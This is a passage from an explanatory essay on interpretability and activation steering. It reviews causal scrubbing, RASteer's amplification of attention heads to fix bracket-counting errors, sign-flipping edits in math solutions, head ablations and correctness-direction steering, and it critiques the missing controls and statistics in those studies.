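If the account is complete, none of these swaps should change the model's behavior. A researcher can't pass this test by naming a few important heads, because the swaps scramble any information the account leaves out.

The method's developers applied it to a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Earlier work had led them to believe that two heads detect whether the first condition holds and a third detects whether the second does. A first-layer head provides the information these heads use by averaging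 over the rest of the string, so the model works with proportions instead of counts, like the small Python model that Gao and colleagues traced.

They scored each account by the share of the model's performance it preserved, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among inputs.

| Account | Loss | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal numbers, one checks the running balance | 0.52 | 88% |
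| The same, but the two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% |
| A fuller account, including how all three heads get their information | 1.22 | 72% |

The score fell as the account became more detailed, because a more detailed account makes more claims that can fail the test. Ablating the three heads would have shown that they matter, but not that more than a quarter of the performance depends on something the explanation leaves out.

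High scores can also be misleading. The account in the first row preserved 88% even though it left out the check on the opening bracket. Strings with equal numbers of each bracket usually pass both versions of the test, so swapping one for another rarely hurts performance. In general, causal scrubbing penalizes an account only slightly if the feature it states closely tracks the real one.

Swapping outputs between prompts would test L30H0 more strictly. If the head carries only the number of brackets needed, its output on one prompt should work in place of its output on any other prompt with the same answer. Within the four templates, the swap would almost certainly work because prompts with the same answer are almost identical. Success with an output from a very different line of code would be much stronger evidence. The tester would also need to show that outputs from prompts with a different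 answer change the prediction, since a head with no effect on the prediction would pass the first test perfectly.

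## Strengthening the components that pass

If bracket errors occur because poor components outweigh good ones, enlarging the outputs of the good ones should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues tested this prediction with RASteer, a method that ranks components by their scores and strengthens the top ones while the model runs.

### How RASteer works

1. Score every component on the training prompts, and count the sub-tasks on which its accuracy reaches 70%.
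2. Sort the components by that count, highest first, and break ties by F1 averaged over the sub-tasks.
3. Multiply the output of each top component by a factor α (alpha) before adding it to the residual stream.
4. Choose α, between 1.1 and 2.0, for each model on the development prompts.
5. Measure the model's accuracy on the test prompts.

RASteer strengthens the same components on every prompt and at every token position, because in practice nobody knows in advance where the model will need closing brackets or how many.

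In the earlier example, one good head adds 6 to `)))` and 4 to `))`, but five poor ones bring the totals to 8.5 and 9, so the model wrongly writes two brackets. With α = 1.5, the good head adds 9 and 6, the totals become 11.5 and 11, and the model writes three.

More generally, let *g* be the wrong token's lead over the correct one, and let *m* be the amount by which the strengthened components together favour the correct token over that wrong one. Strengthening them adds (α − 1)*m* to the correct token's side, so the correct token wins when

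(α − 1)*m* > *g*

In the example, *m* is 2 and *g* is 0.5, so any factor above 1.25 works. Since α never exceeds 2, scaling works only if the chosen components already favour the correct token by more than the whole model favours the wrong one.

That condition covers only direct effects, but a repair could also act through later components. Rai and colleagues don't report *m* or *g*, but both are easy to calculate from saved outputs. Comparing them would show whether the heads' own token scores can account for the repairs.

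### Results on the bracket prompts

GPT-2 XL got none of the three- or four-bracket prompts right on its own. Strengthening five heads raised its accuracy on three brackets to 100%, and strengthening ten raised it to about 100% on both sub-tasks. When the top 60 heads were strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets.

Accuracy on one and two brackets, which was already almost perfect, did not fall. If the strengthened heads simply favoured longer tokens, they would have raised accuracy on the four-bracket prompts but lowered it on the one-bracket ones. The same heads had to support `)` on some prompts and `))))` on others, so their combined output must depend on nesting depth, or on something that rises with it in these templates.

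It is less clear that the credit belongs to the components labelled sound. For five of the models, Rai and colleagues give the smallest number of top-ranked heads that brings accuracy on four brackets to about 100%. Their ranking puts the sound heads first, so their published counts show how many of each set carry the label:

| Model | Accuracy on four brackets before steering | Heads needed | Labelled sound | Labelled faulty |
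|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 1% | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 87% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 83% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Only in CodeLlama-7b does the set consist entirely of sound heads, and that model had few errors to fix. In Llama2-7b, where accuracy rose from 1%, eight of the ten heads pass on one sub-task at most. Strengthening the two sound heads alone, and then the other eight alone, would show which group does the work. (The figure for GPT-2 Medium is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere lists that model among those that needed more than ten heads.)

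The label is even less accurate for the longer lists. Only 12 of GPT-2 Medium's heads pass on any sub-task, so at least 48 of its top 60 pass on none and are on the list only because of their F1 scores.

### Why neurons helped so little

Strengthening neurons had little or no effect, especially in the smaller models. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening 60 neurons had no effect on the three-bracket sub-task, whereas strengthening five attention heads fully repaired performance. Rai and colleagues suggest that neurons are less useful because each can favour the correct token on at most two sub-tasks, and because they may need to act together with other components.

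A simpler explanation is that the chosen neurons were too weak. Neither scoring rule measures strength, so both can select neurons that add almost nothing to the output, and doubling those has no visible effect. Sixty neurons are also less than 0.1% of GPT-2 XL's total. It would be fairer to choose enough neurons to match the heads' combined preference for the correct token, the quantity *m* above.

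It is unclear whether strengthening both neurons and heads works better than strengthening heads alone. The main text describes the results as comparable, but an appendix describes the combination as better than strengthening either alone.

### Choosing between F1, recall and precision

F1 was the best tie-breaker overall, and recall did better than precision. Rai and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on noisy promotion than on selective components.

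The evidence for that reading is thin. The paper describes only one difference between recall and precision in detail, a slight one on four brackets in GPT-2 Large. Recall could also do better for a reason unrelated to how the model chooses among brackets. If a model's wrong answers are often other kinds of token, such as a digit or a comma, heads that raise all four bracket tokens will make the model more likely to output a bracket. Other components could then determine the number of brackets. A list of the wrong tokens that each model wrote before steering would settle this.

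### The failure in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small still performed poorly on four brackets even with 60 of its 144 heads strengthened. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain this from their own scores. The model has only one head that passes on four brackets, but so does GPT-2 Medium, which they could repair. The top 60 heads in the two models also had similar F1 scores on three and four brackets. Rai and colleagues conclude that some unexplored factor is responsible.

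The condition (α − 1)*m* > *g* suggests that the success of steering depends on how far the heads favour the correct token (*m*) and how large a deficit they must overcome (*g*). Accuracy and F1 measure neither amount, so two models whose heads have the same scores can differ greatly in both. The scores are therefore reasonable for choosing heads within a model but poor for predicting whether steering will fix that model.

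### Ordinary code and arithmetic

To check for side effects, Rai and colleagues tested three models with the top 20 heads strengthened on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. They excluded the GPT-2 models because those models can't solve any of the problems.

| Model | Without steering | With steering | Change in problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
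| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

With up to 60 heads, CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b lost 1 to 1.5 percentage points, or about two problems each.

The changes in CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b are too small to mean much. Llama2-7b's gain might be real, but that depends on how many problems it solved only with steering and how many only without. If it gained nine problems and lost none, chance would produce a split at least that uneven 0.4% of the time. If it gained 20 and lost 11, the figure is about 15%. The paper gives a range of factors for this test instead of a single value, so 17.07% may be the best of several runs.

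These figures support the claim that mild steering doesn't badly damage a model's coding. They don't show that it prevents bracket errors in ordinary code, because Rai and colleagues don't report how many solutions had unbalanced brackets before or after steering.

They also tried the method on sums with two operands between 0 and 500. This task has no sub-tasks, so they ranked heads by recall alone and strengthened the top 30:

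| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
| Llama3-8b | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

Pythia's accuracy on multiplication more than doubled, but most of the other gains were modest. (All the percentages fit a test of 1,200 prompts per operation, although the paper describes a test set of 350.)

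Without steering, GPT-2 XL scores 0% on both the four-bracket task and addition. Strengthening heads fixed the bracket task but left addition at 0%, as one would expect if some heads already write the right number of brackets but no head writes the right sum. Steering may therefore help distinguish an answer that other components outweigh from one that the model never computes. The inference is safer when steering succeeds, because a failure could also mean that the ranking missed the useful heads.

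### Heads chosen by circuit discovery

Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by their activation patching effect, averaged over the sub-tasks, and strengthened the heads with the largest effects. In the four models with more than a billion parameters, this worked about as well as RASteer. In the three smaller GPT-2 models, it did not improve performance on the four-bracket sub-task, even when they strengthened 60 heads.

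The comparison puts patching at a disadvantage in the GPT-2 models. Patching needs prompts that the model answers correctly, and none of these models answers a four-bracket prompt correctly. RASteer can score a head whether or not the model succeeds. This is an advantage of scoring components directly, but it also means that the circuit ranking was made without any four-bracket prompts, the sub-task on which it failed.

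For GPT-2 XL, patching could use only prompts that need one or two brackets, along with altered copies that need one more. None of the prompts used to rank the heads needed four brackets, yet strengthening the top heads repaired the four-bracket sub-task. This is better evidence that the heads follow depth in general than RASteer's own test results, because RASteer's training included all four templates. The four-bracket case wasn't fully held out, though, because the development prompts used to choose α included it.

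RASteer's smallest successful sets of heads overlapped with the top circuit heads by 20 to 100%, depending on the model. In CodeLlama-7b, the two methods' top five heads had three in common, and strengthening just those three was enough to reach about 100% accuracy. Strengthening only the shared heads was also enough in Llama2-7b.

In Pythia-6.9b, the two top-five lists share only one head, and strengthening it alone did not improve accuracy. Strengthening the other four heads from either list raised accuracy to about 100%. Rai and colleagues conclude that the model contains redundant useful mechanisms.

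The result is hard to reconcile with the labels, because strengthening four heads that the 70% rule labels faulty worked as well as strengthening four from RASteer's list, at least three of which the rule labels sound. Pythia has only four heads labelled sound, and all of them are in the top five of RASteer's ranking, so the four heads that come only from the circuit list must all be labelled faulty.

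Strengthening some heads sharply reduced accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening RASteer's top ten heads gave about 100% accuracy. When Rai and colleagues also strengthened five heads identified through patching as important at earlier positions, accuracy fell to 4%, and with five more it fell to nearly zero. They propose that such heads carry out intermediate steps, and that enlarging their outputs makes the computation unstable.

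That explanation is plausible, because doubling an earlier output changes the vectors that later heads compare and can redirect their attention. So a component that is essential at its normal strength can be harmful when doubled. But the experiment doesn't show that circuit heads differ from other heads in this way, because Rai and colleagues don't report what happens when they add five random heads to the same ten.

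### What the repairs prove

The test prompts reuse the training templates, so success on them is weak evidence that the method works on other code. The researchers also tuned α on those templates, and they acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated the method's effectiveness.

A more basic problem is that Rai and colleagues describe no control run in which they strengthened the same number of randomly chosen heads. Without one, it's hard to know how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right heads.

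The gap matters most in CodeLlama-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Before steering, Pythia gets 83% of the 150 four-bracket prompts right, so it fails on about 25. Since these prompts differ only in the number, a model that gets most but not all of them right is probably close to a tie between two tokens. A small push toward the correct token would then be enough to correct the failures, and many sets of heads might provide one. That would explain why two disjoint sets work equally well, without the need for two separate mechanisms.

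The small GPT-2 models provide a partial control. Strengthening 60 heads from the circuit ranking didn't improve their performance on four brackets, while strengthening RASteer's heads repaired GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. So strengthening many heads doesn't always produce a repair. The control is only partial because the circuit heads weren't chosen at random, and given what they did in GPT-2 Medium, they could easily perform worse than random heads.

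A proper control would draw sets of random heads from the same layers as RASteer's heads, with outputs of similar size, and choose α for each set on the development prompts. The random sets need this tuning because choosing the best of several factors improves their chance of matching RASteer's accuracy. With 99 random sets, a tester could report how many matched it. In GPT-2 XL, where accuracy starts at 0%, RASteer might well outperform the random sets by a wide margin.

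Even if strengthening the good components clearly reduced errors, this wouldn't show what caused them. Strengthening helps whether a rival token had too much support or the correct token had too little, so it can't replace a direct test that weakens the faulty components.

### Flipping a wrong sign

Agarwal and colleagues, who traced sign errors in mathematics to late feed-forward layers, intervened with more controls. They took the difference between the unembedding columns for minus and plus, adjusted it for the final normalisation and scaled it to length 1. Call this vector *d*. It points in the direction that raises minus and lowers plus. For a layer's output *h*, the edit is

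*h* → *h* − α(*h* · *d*)*d*

This multiplies the part of the output that lies along *d* by 1 − α and leaves the rest unchanged. With α = 1 that part disappears, and with α = 3 it becomes twice as large in the opposite direction.

They applied the edit at two late layers in each model, at the token just before the sign, while replaying the model's own solution. They then counted how often a written minus lost its lead to plus. The table gives these flips for α = 3 on data that they had not used to choose the layers, next to the share of errors in which the sign's lead peaks in the last quarter of the network:

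| Model | Determinants: late peak | Flipped | Integrals: late peak | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 97% | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral-Small | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 95% | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Gemma-3 | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 70% | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| Qwen-2.5 | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 100% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 100% | 3 of 68 (4%) |

A random direction of matched size flipped only 1 of 923 cases across the experiment, including the data used to choose the layers. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the disturbance, not just its presence.

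The flip rate ranges from 4% to 93%, although the location looks equally clear everywhere. The 93% figure comes from 14 cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 66% to nearly 100%. In Llama-3.3, 9 of the 42 flips on determinants did harm by reversing a sign that was already correct at that point. The researchers couldn't score whole rewritten solutions at scale, so the figures describe single signs, not final answers.

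The edit does just as much damage to correct answers. In Llama-3.3, it overturned 131 of 138 correct minuses on determinants and all 24 on integrals, but none of the 118 correct pluses on either task, so the edit removes minuses there whether they are right or wrong. In Mistral-Small, it also broke 121 of 138 correct pluses. If tested only on errors, the edit would appear to correct them. RASteer does better on the equivalent check because it left the one- and two-bracket prompts intact.

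### Why Phi-4 resists

The wrong sign led by much more in Phi-4 than in the other models. On the data that Agarwal and colleagues used to choose layers, its median lead in Phi-4 was 17.8 logits on determinants, and its lead was at least 28 logits on most integrals. The other models' medians were mostly between 0.5 and 7.5. With α = 3, the edit removed a little under half of the lead in Phi-4, whatever its size. It flipped only two signs in this set, the two with the smallest leads (3.5 and 3.75 logits).

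In addition, about 15 feed-forward layers contribute to the lead, and the two that the researchers edited supply only 19% of those layers' positive contribution on determinants and 26% on integrals. Replacing all 15 layers' outputs with averages lowered the lead on determinants by 1.34 logits, much less than expected from the readout, so other components probably make up for the loss.

Phi-4 also responds to these edits, but the models differ in how large α must be. With α = 12, editing one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, and editing another flipped 29 of 40 integral errors.

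Agarwal and colleagues conclude that localisation doesn't imply steerability. The evidence supports this for their measure of localisation, which is how late the sign's lead peaks. But that measure is loose, because the last quarter of a 40-layer network still contains about ten layers. By the stricter standard of how few layers produce the lead, Phi-4 is poorly localised, so its resistance to steering is much less surprising.

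They also suggest that stamps, which push one fixed sign, are easier to edit than amplifiers, which support whichever sign the model is writing. Their results don't fit this well. Llama-3.3 is the clearest amplifier but has the highest flip rate on integrals, while Qwen-2.5 is the clearest stamp but has the lowest rate on both tasks of any model except Phi-4. The size of the lead may explain the flip rates better. They predicted before the final test that Phi-4 would resist the edit, but they based this on trial interventions, not on where the layers are.

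### Removing the highest-scoring heads

Agarwal and colleagues also scored single heads by their direct contribution to the wrong sign's lead, then removed them. On Qwen-2.5's determinants, head 44 in layer 77 (L77H44) scored highest, adding 0.36 logits. Removing it reduced the wrong sign's average lead of 5.19 by only 0.17 and flipped none of the 147 errors. Removing every head in that layer at once also flipped none.

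The readout and the ablation don't really conflict, because a head that supplies 0.36 of a 5.19-logit lead can't reverse that lead alone. The top-ranked head contributes more than any other, but its contribution can still be small.

The readout and removal results conflict for head L36H33 in Phi-4. Its readout was 2.89 logits on determinants and 3.99 on integrals, higher than that of any feed-forward layer in the model. But removing the head lowered the correct token's lead over the distractors by at most 0.46, and this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

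Gemma-3 has the opposite problem, because a test based on component logits would discard two heads that affect its output. Both heads are in layer 60 and had a direct contribution of almost exactly zero. On new integral errors, removing one lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 logits on average, and removing the other raised it by 0.51. Removing either head alone flipped no signs, but removing the whole group of heads that supports the wrong sign flipped 5 of 73. The two heads seem to act through the feed-forward layers that follow them.

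The results for sets of layers show why random controls are useful. In Llama-3.3, removing the sign direction from five chosen layers lowered the wrong sign's lead on integrals by 7.09 logits out of 14.61. Forty random sets of five layers averaged a drop of 0.29, and none exceeded 0.96. In Phi-4, removing it from the chosen layers lowered the lead on determinants by 0.19, while the random sets averaged a drop of 2.70. Without the random controls, the researchers would have seen the slight reduction in Phi-4 but missed that random layers did better.

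Replacing the output of layer 79 in Llama-3.3 with its average over correct solutions appeared to fix 27 of 189 determinant errors. But correct and incorrect solutions contain different mixtures of plus and minus signs, so a second control averaged only over correct solutions with the same written sign. The number of errors fixed then fell to 8.

### Steering heads that track correctness

RASteer strengthens heads that favour a particular correct token. A more ambitious approach is to find heads whose activity indicates whether the model's reasoning is going well, and push that activity towards "correct". Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* and found no consistent benefit.

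They trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model gets six numbers and a target, combines the numbers two at a time, and can go back when it reaches a dead end. For example, to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. The trained model solved 71% of new puzzles.

The researchers first checked whether a simple classifier could predict success from the model's activations. Near the end of a solution, the classifier scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 94% of the time. This isn't surprising, since the model has done most of its work by then, but prediction was also well above chance early on.

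They then built steering vectors in three ways: from the classifier's weights, from the difference between average activations in successful and failed attempts, and by directly training a vector to make correct answers more likely. They added these to the outputs of selected heads and had the model solve 256 puzzles again. At best, steering corrected five wrong answers. The difference vector that did this also made four right answers wrong, and the trained vector made three wrong. Steering all 22 available heads with the classifier's vector corrected three wrong answers and made seven right ones wrong.

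Unlike the bracket study, this one included random heads. Neither the selected heads nor the random ones produced a consistent improvement. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did affect the model, changing the length of its solutions and how often it backtracked.

With 256 puzzles, the experiment could easily miss a gain of a percentage point or two. But the model gets about 74 of the puzzles wrong without steering, so an improvement about as large as RASteer's would have been obvious.

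The result doesn't contradict the bracket study, because the two methods add different information. Strengthening a head that writes `)))` adds support for a specific answer, but a vector that means "this is going well" doesn't specify whether the next move should be 10 × 50 or 6 × 75. Nwadike and colleagues didn't test a closer equivalent of RASteer, which would score each head on whether it promotes the tokens of a good next move over those of a dead end, then multiply the outputs of the heads that pass.
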